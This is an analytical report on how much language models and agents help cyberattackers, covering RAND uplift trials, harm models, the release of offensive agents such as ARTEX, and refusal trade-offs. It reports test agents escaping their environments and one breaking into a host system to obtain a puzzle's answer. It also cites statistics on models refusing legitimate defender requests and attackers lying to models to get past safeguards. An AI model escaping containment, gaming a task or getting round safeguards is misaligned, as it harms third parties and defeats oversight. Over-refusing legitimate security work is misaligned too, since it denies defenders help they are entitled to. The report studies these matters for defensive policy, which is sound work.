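In a trial that ended in January 2026, chatbots gave people little or no measurable help in completing practice attacks. A few months later, an agent completed the same attacks almost unaided for less than $20 in total. People can now use an agent to carry out some attacks they lack the skill to do themselves, but nobody has measured how much extra damage this causes.

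### Compared with what?

Uplift is the result of a subtraction. If s₁ is the share of people who complete a task with a language model, and s₀ is the share of similar people who complete it without one, then

uplift = s₁ − s₀

Using a language model can make people do worse, for instance if it gives bad advice and they waste time following it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

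Uplift also depends on what people can use instead of a model. In this invented example, novices try to break into a practice computer. The two groups in each row have the same tools, except that only one group has the model.

| Tools that both groups have | Success without a model | Success with a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| A search engine | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
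| A search engine and a ready-made attack tool | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The 25-point figure is a fair measure of how much someone with no other help can learn from the model. The 5-point figure is more relevant to crime, because criminals already have search engines and can rent or download attack tools.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments of this kind in cyber security, biology and other fields. They found that comparison groups vary widely. Some have only a basic internet search, while others can consult human experts, so two studies can report different uplift for the same model without either being wrong. People in a comparison group can also cheat by using a chatbot, which is easier to get hold of than the drug in a drug trial. If enough of them do, the model will seem to add less than it does.

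Speed and scale matter as well as success. A model that doesn't change an attacker's chance of breaking into a computer may still let them do it in half the time, or attack ten computers instead of one.

### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much models help attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people eight hours to work on a set of hacking challenges (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Some were novices and others had a technical background. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots, and the other half could not use AI.

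The challenges involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a complete attack in successive steps. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nearly everyone failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. The easiest chain produced a difference, and so did the time people took:

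| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share completing the easiest chain | 18 points higher | 5 points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The speed figures and most of the estimates for completing a chain are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could have produced differences this large even if AI had no effect.

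Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave novices some basic skills, some motivation to carry on, or both. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues likewise found that novices got nearly one step further on average with a model's code than with the internet alone.

Help with the first steps of an attack can matter more than the number of completed attacks in a small trial suggests. If 40% of novices get past the first step and 10% of those finish, 4% complete the attack. If a model gets 80% past the first step and nothing else changes, 8% complete it. In a trial with 25 people in each group, that is one person compared with two, a difference too small to detect reliably. Among 10,000 would-be attackers, it is 400 compared with 800.

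That calculation assumes that the extra people who start are as capable as those who would have started anyway. They probably aren't, so the true gain would be smaller.

A model refused to answer half of the participants with AI at least once. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, if the trial's two groups were the same size) needed three or more further messages. The trial therefore measured what models add with their safeguards in place. An attacker who uses an open-weight model may meet fewer refusals, but also gets a different and perhaps weaker model.

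### Too few people to tell

A difference of 18 percentage points would be important if it were real. But if each group had 25 novices and about half of them completed the chain, the margin of error for the difference would be about 28 points, as it was in Heiding and colleagues' phishing trial, which had groups of that size. The true effect could be anywhere from a 10-point decrease in the novices' success rate to a 46-point increase, so a trial of that size could not establish that there was uplift or rule out a large amount of it.

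The group size is an assumption, but other plausible sizes lead to the same conclusion. If the 157 participants had been divided evenly into four groups of about 39, the margin would still be 22 points. It would be smaller if few people completed the chain. For example, with 25 people in each group and success rates of 10% and 28%, the margin would be 21 points, just above the 18-point difference.

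The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. Novices gained 18 points and technical participants gained 5, but the 13-point gap between those gains has a margin of error of 39 points, because it combines the sampling errors of four groups of 25 people each.

Researchers would need about 240 novices, half of them with AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 18 points. Few studies are that large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants.

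The result for the harder chains is more informative because nearly everyone with AI failed, so the chatbots of 2025 can't have made success likely for people like the participants. If none of 25 people completes a chain, the true success rate is unlikely to be above 11%.

The speed figures have a different problem, because they cover only people who finished. For example, five novices might complete a challenge without AI in an average of four hours. With AI, those five might average two hours, and five weaker novices who would have failed without it might average six. The overall average would still be four hours, so AI would appear to save no time even though it helped all ten. The figures could also overstate the time saved, if the model's help discourages slow and careful people from finishing.

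Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or other volunteers, who have different motives and nothing to fear from the police. Larger groups wouldn't solve this problem. Study conditions may also differ from real ones. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about whether the practice systems in a cyber security study resembled real systems: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

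Practice with language models also matters. Another interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected complete novices to gain little from a model at first because they don't know how to use it, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. A criminal who uses chatbots every day may therefore gain more than a volunteer who is new to them.

### Do beginners or experts gain more?

RAND's results suggest that novices gain more from AI, but a large hacking competition in November 2025 seemed to show the opposite. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that didn't. The best teams worked 4.1 times as fast with AI, while teams overall worked about 1.4 times as fast. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 46% of the others.

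IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for the less skilled teams. The data can't show that AI hindered them, because teams were not randomly assigned to use it. Teams that arrive at a competition with a working agent may be keener or better prepared, and beginners who rely on one may have joined because they couldn't compete without it. Hack The Box also has an interest in the finding that expertise still matters, because it sells training in these skills.

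The two results could both be right, because uplift depends on how hard the task is for the person attempting it. These success rates are invented:

| Task | User | Without a model | With a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Novice | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easy | Expert | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Hard | Novice | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Hard | Expert | 20% | 45% | 25 points |

Whether models help beginners or experts more may depend on how hard the task is, as long as a person has to do part of the work. Experts have little room to improve on an easy task, and novices can't make use of the model's help on a hard one, perhaps because it contains mistakes that only an expert would spot. RAND found its larger gain for novices on the easiest of its three chains, while the competition's challenges were meant for skilled people.

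### From helping a novice to replacing one

RAND soon gave the same challenges to an agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and did little else except deal with programs that had stopped responding.

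Eight hours of work costs $276 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour and $18 at the global average of $2.25. A novice on the global average wage costs about as much for one day as the agent did for every challenge, and in the earlier trial almost all the novices failed the harder ones.

The second study had no volunteers, so it doesn't measure uplift in the same way as the first. The trial measured how much better people do when they can consult a chatbot. They still had to understand its advice, apply it and notice when it was wrong. When an agent does the work itself, s₁ hardly depends on the user. If the agent completes a chain every time, the uplift is 1 − s₀, which is greatest for people who were least able to complete the chain without it.

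The number of attackers then depends on how many people want to break into a computer and can install the software, rather than on how many can learn to break in. Sperisen and colleagues note that installing Claude Code may still put off people without technical skills, but that a chatbot can help them do it.

Ready-made scripts already let some people attack without much skill, but a skilled person had to write each one. An agent can write a script for the specific computer it is attacking, run it and correct the errors. An agent therefore probably helps attackers only a little where a reliable script is already in circulation, and more where the target is slightly unusual. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will share open-weight models much as they share scripts.

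Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but they didn't watch any novices try. The researchers knew the challenges, could recognise a real success, and knew when to step in. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a study of hacking competitions where people worked with models, notes more generally that a correct final answer doesn't show how much of the work came from the model and how much from a person steering it.

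In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which made the run easier than it should have been. This suggests that a company that cleans up only part of a break-in may save the next attacker time and money.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of better models, because RAND changed more than the models between the two studies. It also replaced a chatbot with an agent and removed most of the human work. In the university network test, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in one agent as in another, so the agent software may account for much of the improvement. Attackers benefit from both better models and better software, so the distinction matters mainly to people trying to predict what the next model will add.

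RAND's challenges have already become too easy to reveal differences between the best systems. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, models had also beaten AISI's hardest practice network.

### A moving baseline

Once most attackers use language models, it is no longer realistic to compare a new model with having no model at all. It is more useful to compare it with the older models people already have. Each new model may add only a little by that measure, even if the total increase is large.

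Suppose 20% of novices can complete an attack without a model, and each of five successive models raises that share by 5 points. Each company's release adds only 5 points to what was already available, too little for any trial of ordinary size to detect. Yet by the fifth model, 45% of novices can complete the attack. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem.

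The baseline rises quickly because free models are close behind the best commercial ones. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, they also cost a fraction as much to use. If the gap stays at about four months, that is how long a new commercial model offers attackers anything they can't get from a free one. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best models to prepare.

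This is also why the most capable model may not add the most to crime. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models. An attacker who wants to attack 10,000 badly protected companies cares a great deal about the cost of each attempt, and has little use for a model that can also break into a well-protected one.

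### From a solved challenge to harm

RAND's second study shows that an agent can do certain technical work, but not how much damage people will do with it. Like most such tests, it used planted flaws, had no defenders, and didn't require anyone to make money from the result or avoid arrest. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that such tests leave out what AI does for defenders.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to connect what models can do with the harm that might follow. They multiply four quantities:

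expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

A model can increase any of the four quantities. Murray and colleagues use "efficacy uplift" for a higher chance of success, "volume uplift" for a larger number of attacks, and "target uplift" for the ability to attack bigger, richer or better defended victims. Because the quantities multiply, doubling the number of attempts causes as much extra loss as doubling the chance of success. Trials like RAND's mainly measure the chance of success.

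The researchers applied this formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For seven of the nine, they estimated that the best models of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The estimated loss rose most for phishing by amateurs, largely because models can research people and write tailored emails. No single quantity explained the increase across all nine. In the ransomware cases, AI seemed to bring more attacks on small firms, but there was little sign that it helped criminals move up to large ones.

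These are estimates, and most came from language models that the researchers had asked to play security experts. Nine human experts estimated the same quantities for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. They expected a much larger increase in total losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The expected loss fell for espionage by top state groups and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall seems to come from their tendency to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which had a higher average because they allowed a small chance of enormous losses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

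An earlier exercise, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), relied only on human experts. The seven experts considered a criminal group with a 25% chance of developing malware and using it successfully. They thought the models of the time, now almost two years old, might provide an uplift of 5–10%. This could mean percentage points, which would raise the group's chance to 30–35%, or a proportional increase, which would raise it only to 26–27.5%.

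### Would something else hold attackers back?

Even if agents are good at breaking into computers, they may add little harm if other parts of the crime are harder to speed up. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make this argument about phishing. If the work of writing emails had been limiting criminals, phishing should have increased sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports between 2022 and 2023.

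The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise in phishing, then a sudden drop after March 2023. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. The loss of free web addresses reduced phishing more than free text from language models increased it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the supply of emails was probably not what limited phishing.

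The inference is reasonable for those years, but the data are old. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that few attackers seemed to use models for phishing, and they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt them. Hao and colleagues' later estimates for spam show much wider use, but they don't show that it produced more victims. Counts of phishing attacks also can't show whether each attack has become more effective.

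Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that some scammers may not want convincing emails. They cite Cormac Herley, who argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most credulous people reply. This saves them from spending hours on people who will never pay. But the tactic makes sense only while a person has to answer the replies. If a model can answer them for a few cents, a scammer can afford to attract less credulous people too, so automating the replies may remove the reason to keep the emails implausible.

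The most likely bottlenecks for break-ins are cashing out, patching (installing fixes for known flaws) and defenders. The table applies Murray and colleagues' formula to an invented extortion gang, which has an agent in every row except the first.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Victims who lose money | Loss per victim | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $20,000 | $1 million |
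| The agent doubles the chance of success | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| The agent allows ten times as many attempts | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Ten times as many attempts, but the gang can extort only 60 victims | 10,000 | 5% | 60 | $20,000 | $1.2 million |
| Ten times as many attempts, and the gang picks the 60 richest victims | 10,000 | 5% | 60 | $60,000 | $3.6 million |
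| Ten times as many attempts, but better defence cuts the chance of success | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | $20,000 | $1 million |

If the gang lacks the people to negotiate with victims and launder the money, a tenfold increase in attempts adds only 20% to the losses. This is the sceptic's strongest argument, and it fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about romance scams, where senior staff still handled the laundering.

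However, the harm can still grow when the number of victims is limited, because a gang with 500 break-ins to choose from can ignore the poorest victims. In the table, this triples the loss per victim. Models have also begun to help attackers sort stolen files and work out how much a victim can pay. Attackers who don't want money, such as the spies of GTG-20006 or the activist behind GTG-50029, don't need to cash out.

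Defenders can cancel out even a very large increase in attempts, as the last row of the table shows. The AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* stopped the attacker completely in some conditions, but many firms have no one monitoring their systems for attacks. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their estimates, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. This omission makes their figures too high wherever defenders keep up.

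### Speed and scale without new skill

The reply to the bottleneck argument is that attackers can cause more harm without new abilities. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) summarises research released around Black Hat, a large security conference in August. The research found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced.

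Speed alone can matter when attackers exploit flaws that already have a fix. Suppose a software company releases a fix on the 1st of the month and Brackwell Boilers installs it on the 15th. If criminals take a week to turn the fix into a working exploit, Brackwell is exposed for seven days. If an AI agent does it on the first day, Brackwell is exposed to the same attack for about 14 days. The difference would be small for a company that installs fixes within a day.

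Speed also weakens one of the defenders' traditional advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "attack takes time" as an advantage for defenders, who can use that time to notice and respond. It also lists advantages for attackers, such as needing to succeed only once and choosing when to strike. An agent that works through the night makes that choice of timing more valuable. Defenders still have the advantage that attackers are breaking the law and can be arrested.

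The ability to attack many targets matters most when each attack needs little precision. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* notes that exploiting known flaws demands less precision than exploiting unknown ones, although attackers still need some understanding of the target and resources of their own. An agent that breaks into one company in 100 is little use to a spy who needs to get into a particular company, but it could be useful to a criminal who will take any victim and can make 10,000 attempts to get 100 break-ins, provided that the failed attempts take few resources and don't lead the police to the criminal.

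The NCSC reported that attacks increased in autumn 2026 without any new capability, which supports this reply as far as the number of attacks is concerned. But neither the NCSC nor the American agencies have published figures for the resulting losses, so the additional attacks could have produced many more victims or mostly failed.

Better data could do more to answer this question than another hacking test. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security analysts build a shared database linking the misuse of models to actual attacks. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that companies often release products in stages, and suggested comparing people who get access early with those who have to wait. Using this method to study crime would require matching attackers' accounts to their victims, and most victims never learn whether a model was involved.

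## Should researchers build and publish attacks that use language models?

Researchers usually have good reason to test attacks that use language models and to publish what they find. The case for publishing a working tool is weaker, because people can keep using it after its author withdraws it. In October 2026 the developer of ARTEX, an agent for penetration testing, withdrew it after learning that attackers were using it. Over the next seven weeks, researchers found thousands of new installations on the internet.

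The dilemma rests on three claims: defenders need realistic demonstrations to prepare for an attack, attackers can reuse those demonstrations, and defenders have to guess what they will face if researchers withhold them. All three are partly true, but they apply to some kinds of publication much more than to others.

### Do defenders need the attack itself?

Some demonstrations have taught defenders things they would have struggled to learn otherwise. The university in Braunschweig, for example, discovered that its commercial spam filter stopped almost none of the tailored phishing emails. But many defences don't require a demonstration, since a company can install a fix without first seeing an agent exploit the flaw.

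*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present agents for penetration testing. In 39 of them, the authors justified their agent by saying it would ease a shortage of testers or make testing available to more people. Only eight papers mentioned preparing defenders.

A firm that wants to test its own network needs the tool itself, but one that wants to prepare for attackers mostly needs to know what the tool can do, how to spot it and how to stop it. Few of the papers explained that. Four gave defenders advice specific to language models, and another 13 gave general security advice.

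Whether attackers can reuse a demonstration depends on what the researchers publish. Anyone who has a working agent can direct it at a new target, which isn't possible with only a reported result, such as the share of people who clicked a phishing link.

An agent is also harder to publish safely than an ordinary exploit. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can practice responsible disclosure, which means telling the program's maker privately, waiting for a fix and then publishing. The published exploit becomes less useful as more people install the fix. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that responsible disclosure hardly works for agents. An agent doesn't depend on one flaw, so there is no single maker to tell and no fix to wait for.

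An agent can become more dangerous after its release, because users can connect it to a newer model. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of one prototype, cochise, rose 16- to 25-fold with models released from about November 2025. A 16-fold improvement would raise a success rate of 2%, which may seem harmless, to 32%. Only two of the 54 papers warned that better models would make their agent easier to abuse.

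The third claim, that withholding an attack leaves defenders unsure what to guard against, is true if researchers withhold everything. But they can publish their results and the warning signs of an attack without releasing the code. Withholding the code does make the work harder for outsiders to check, and critics made the same complaint about Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

### Deceiving people in experiments

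People who know that an email is a test won't react to it as they would to a real one, so researchers who study phishing have to accept either incomplete consent or a less realistic test.

The volunteers in Heiding's second trial had agreed to take part in a study, but not in a phishing test. The sign-up survey mentioned targeted marketing emails but not that the researchers would record clicks, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers considered this deception necessary because an honest description would have made people suspicious. A university ethics board reviewed the plan in advance, and the researchers told the volunteers the truth afterwards.

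This design respects people's choices better than testing them without asking, although the volunteers could not agree to something they didn't know about. It is also less realistic. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they had more reason than most people to open one from a stranger.

Czybik and colleagues got closer to real working conditions by not asking staff for individual consent. Their trial was part of the university's mandatory security training, so staff could not opt out. Like many European institutions, the university and the researchers' own institute had no ethics board, so the researchers got approval from the university's administration, the data protection officers of both institutions and the personnel council, which staff elect to protect their working conditions.

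A council's approval is not the same as each person's consent, but this council did influence the trial. Together with the administration, it required the researchers to warn staff beforehand. It also insisted that nobody be able to link a click to a person, so that the university couldn't punish anyone for clicking. As a result, nobody could withdraw from the study afterwards, because the researchers didn't know whose clicks to delete.

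The researchers justify the study partly by saying that the university would have sent its staff phishing emails anyway. That is a better defence of the generic emails than of the tailored ones, since ordinary training doesn't involve searching the web for thousands of employees and having a model write profiles of them. They limited the intrusion by keeping the data on their own servers and deleting it after the study. They also read every email before sending it and removed four.

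Some of these protections, particularly the warning to staff, made the attack less realistic. The university's privacy requirements were one reason the researchers used small models on their own computers.

Julian Hazell avoided the problem of deceiving people without their consent by never sending the phishing emails written for British members of parliament. As a result, he couldn't find out whether any of them would have clicked.

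In 2023 it was useful just to show how cheaply a language model could write phishing emails. Larger trials have since measured how often people click on them, so a study that sends no emails would now add less, as would a trial that only repeats earlier ones. Researchers could more easily justify deceiving people to test a defence, such as a new kind of training or warning, because the results might protect the participants themselves.

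### The ransomware that came from a university

Researchers who build a working attack can lose control of it without deciding to release it. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used an open-weight model to write code to search, copy and encrypt a victim's files. ESET had not seen anyone use PromptLock in an attack and thought it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished.

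PromptLock turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering had built to find out whether a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. While testing it, they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, where security companies search for new malware. Nothing in the files identified them as academic work. ESET updated its announcement but still described PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

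The mix-up did no known harm to victims, but it misled the public about the threat. More than two months later, Google still listed PromptLock among malware that uses AI.

A label in the files would have helped ESET, but security companies can't rely on labels. The British seller of ransomware written with Claude also said the product was for education and research. Researchers would help more by telling the main security companies about a prototype before testing it on a public service, and by giving them a contact at the university who can confirm that it is research.

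According to Happe and colleagues, the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself took place in July 2026, less than a year after PromptLock was announced. The prototype was therefore a realistic warning. There is no public evidence that the later attackers copied it, and by then they could have built something similar with much better models.

Even an attack meant only for the laboratory carries some risk. In incidents made public in July 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent was supposed to solve a hacking puzzle, but broke into the system that hosted the puzzle to get the answer. Of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's collection, 49 described some way of keeping the agent under control, but only 18 described more than one.

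### ARTEX and the problem of taking a tool back

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Attackers were using it by August. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice that describes two of their campaigns. In one, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they attacked customers of a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts.

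Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October. In a statement quoted by Cox (2026) in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, the developer called the misuse "entirely counter to my original intent". An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the same day, and by 24 November people had copied it more than 6,900 times.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which people operate the tool, visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after ARTEX was taken down.

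A console shows that somebody has installed ARTEX, but not what they have done with it. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers. A single console might be used to attack hundreds of organisations or none.

The count also has errors in both directions. The researchers counted internet addresses, so they counted a console twice if it moved to a new server. They missed any console whose owner had hidden it from the internet, as a careful attacker would.

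Only some of the 8,427 consoles were online at any one time. Half were reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, cites a figure of 1,465 for early November from the internet-scanning company Censys. Rapid growth during the month probably explains some of the difference.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the roughly 1,400 installations researchers had found by then were in use alongside other malicious tools. This gives some indication of how many operators were attackers, but penetration testers use many of the same tools as criminals, so that tenth may include some legitimate users. The FBI's cases are much better evidence of harm than any count of installations.

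The number of new ARTEX consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the developer removed it from GitHub. The removal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading, but the figures don't show whether it helped or made things worse. Reports of the attacks were making ARTEX famous at the same time, so it might have spread just as quickly if it had stayed on GitHub.

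ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, had a similar problem with CyberStrikeAI, another penetration-testing agent, which it bought in September. The company withdrew the public version in November because attackers were abusing it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The tool's GitHub page had told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. By the time ThreatBook removed the public version, people had made more than 1,300 copies, and some were still available.

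A new attack tool can add to the danger even when alternatives exist. Similar agents were available before ARTEX, but ARTEX soon had far more visible consoles than any of its rivals, which suggests that it was more convenient, more effective or better known. Developers can argue that attackers would have found another tool anyway, and the added danger is probably less than the tool's popularity implies.

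### What researchers do with their own tools

Happe and Cito recorded what the 54 papers said about releasing the agent. "Prompts" here are the written instructions the agent sends to its model.

| What happened to the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| The authors published the code | 21 |
| They published prompts for attacks, but not the code | 6 |
| They withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons | 4 |
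| They didn't say | 23 |

Many authors released code or prompts knowing they could be misused. Of the 27 papers that did so, 19 discussed possible misuse, compared with 12 of the other 27. Only eight of all 54 papers reported a concrete measure to protect the public, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. In four of those eight, the only such measure was to withhold the code or restrict access to it.

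The audit covers what researchers wrote, so it may miss precautions they took but didn't mention. Researchers on some of the 23 papers that mention none may have kept their code private for safety, while others may have published it later.

Nine papers reported bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. This is a missed opportunity, because a provider can improve its safeguards much as a software maker can fix a flaw. Telling the provider first would give it time to act before the method becomes public. This would help less with open-weight models, since the developer can't update copies already downloaded.

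Happe and Cito faced the same choice with *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which they wrote with Kaplan, and they released all their prototypes and data. They argued that criminals were already using language models, so keeping research secret could not contain the threat, and that defenders could learn from the recorded attacks. They added that models small enough to run on one's own computer were not yet good enough for the task, and that the more capable GPT-4-Turbo was expensive.

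The first argument still has some force, but the reassurances about weak and expensive models are out of date. By 2026, Happe and colleagues were citing research in which small local models achieved competitive results. They think researchers can now rely less on the claim that their prototypes are too weak for criminals to use. They recommend that researchers put defence first and keep the attacking parts of their systems behind access controls.

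They are reluctant to blame a tool's maker for everything that happens after its release. They argue that the maker is less to blame if a later model gets round the tool's safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That excuse is weaker for tools released now. A researcher may not know what the next model will be able to do, but after several years of rapid progress, they can safely expect it to be better at hacking.

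### Full release, partial release or private disclosure

The main options differ in who can check the research and how much work they leave for an attacker.

| | Full release | Partial release | Private disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Code, prompts and data | Results and some of the parts | Results, with the tool reserved for chosen partners |
| Who can check the work | Anyone | Anyone who can rebuild the rest | The partners |
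| What an attacker needs | A copy | The skill and time to rebuild the rest | A leak, or the ability to start from scratch |

Full release is best for science and for organisations that can't afford professional testers. It also lets defenders study a tool before they meet it in an attack. But attackers get it on the same day, and they can often act faster than a defender who has to change how a whole organisation works.

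Czybik and colleagues published their prompts but withheld their code, which they thought had few harmless uses. They offered to share the code with security institutions and academic collaborators who agreed to confidentiality and passed an ethical review.

The researchers argue that misusing their results without the code would take notable effort, but elsewhere in the paper they describe their system as straightforward to build. Coding agents have made such work easier still, so withholding code now delays attackers less than it used to. More generally, if a partial release describes an experiment in enough detail for another scientist to repeat it, a criminal may be able to repeat it too.

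Private disclosure avoids much of this risk, but readers have to trust the researchers and their partners. It works best when an obvious partner, such as a model provider whose safeguards have failed, can act on the information. It does less for a small firm that is left out of the disclosure.

For most attacking agents, the best option seems to be publishing the results and advice for defenders, and sharing the code privately with people who need to check it. Releasing the code publicly makes more sense when defenders have to run the tool themselves to benefit from it and it adds little to what attackers already have. Researchers should make this decision with the next generation of models in mind, because they can't undo a release.

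Conferences are starting to press researchers on these choices. Six leading security conferences reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers that don't meet their ethics requirements. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to explain how they reduced the possible harms or to list the risks that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them just by describing the danger. They want conferences to ask explicitly how authors released their code and how defenders can protect themselves against it.

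## Who should be allowed to use language models for attack work?

Anyone can ask a language model to review code or help install a security fix. But in 2026 the leading AI companies began reserving their strongest attack tools for people whose identity and work they had checked. These rules keep out some legitimate testers, and attackers can partly get around them by using open-weight models or stolen accounts. The best argument for the rules is that they give software makers a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

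### The same words from two people

Suppose a software company announces a flaw in the program that Brackwell Boilers' staff use to log in from home. Brackwell's IT contractor asks a model to check whether the flaw affects the firm's server, and later a criminal sends the same request. The model should help the contractor and refuse the criminal, but the requests differ only in who sent them and whether Brackwell gave that person permission, and the model has no access to either fact.

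The contractor could mention having permission, but the criminal could say the same, and attackers have already lied to Claude about who they were.

A model can sometimes give help that is useful only to the contractor, such as explaining how to look up the program's version on the server itself, which requires an account there. Help with checking from outside or exploiting the flaw is just as useful to a criminal, but a penetration tester often has to check from outside and may need to exploit the flaw to convince the owner that it is serious.

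### Refusing a defender or helping an attacker

A company that filters requests for attack work can mistakenly refuse a defender or help an attacker. With a stricter filter, it helps fewer attackers but refuses more defenders. In this invented example, a model receives 10,000 requests for help with security testing, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers.

| Filter | Defenders refused | Attackers refused | Attackers helped |
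|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 198 (2%) | 60 | 40 |
| Medium | 990 (10%) | 85 | 15 |
| Strict | 2,970 (30%) | 95 | 5 |

The medium filter refuses 792 more defenders and 25 more attackers than the lenient one, or about 32 defenders for each attacker. The strict filter refuses 198 more defenders than the medium one for each additional attacker. If each refusal costs a defender $20 of working time, moving from medium to strict costs defenders $3,960 per additional attacker refused. That is a low price for refusing someone who would otherwise have emptied a hospital's database, but a high one for refusing a teenager who would have given up anyway. If half of the refused attackers switch to another model, the cost per attacker stopped doubles.

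A company can escape this trade-off only by getting better at telling the two groups apart, either from the request or from information about the person who sent it.

### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professionals acting as attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 6.6%.

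The models refused most often when the work most resembled an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to break into and 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, but none about reading activity logs. These figures include vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional, so some of the students got partial help.

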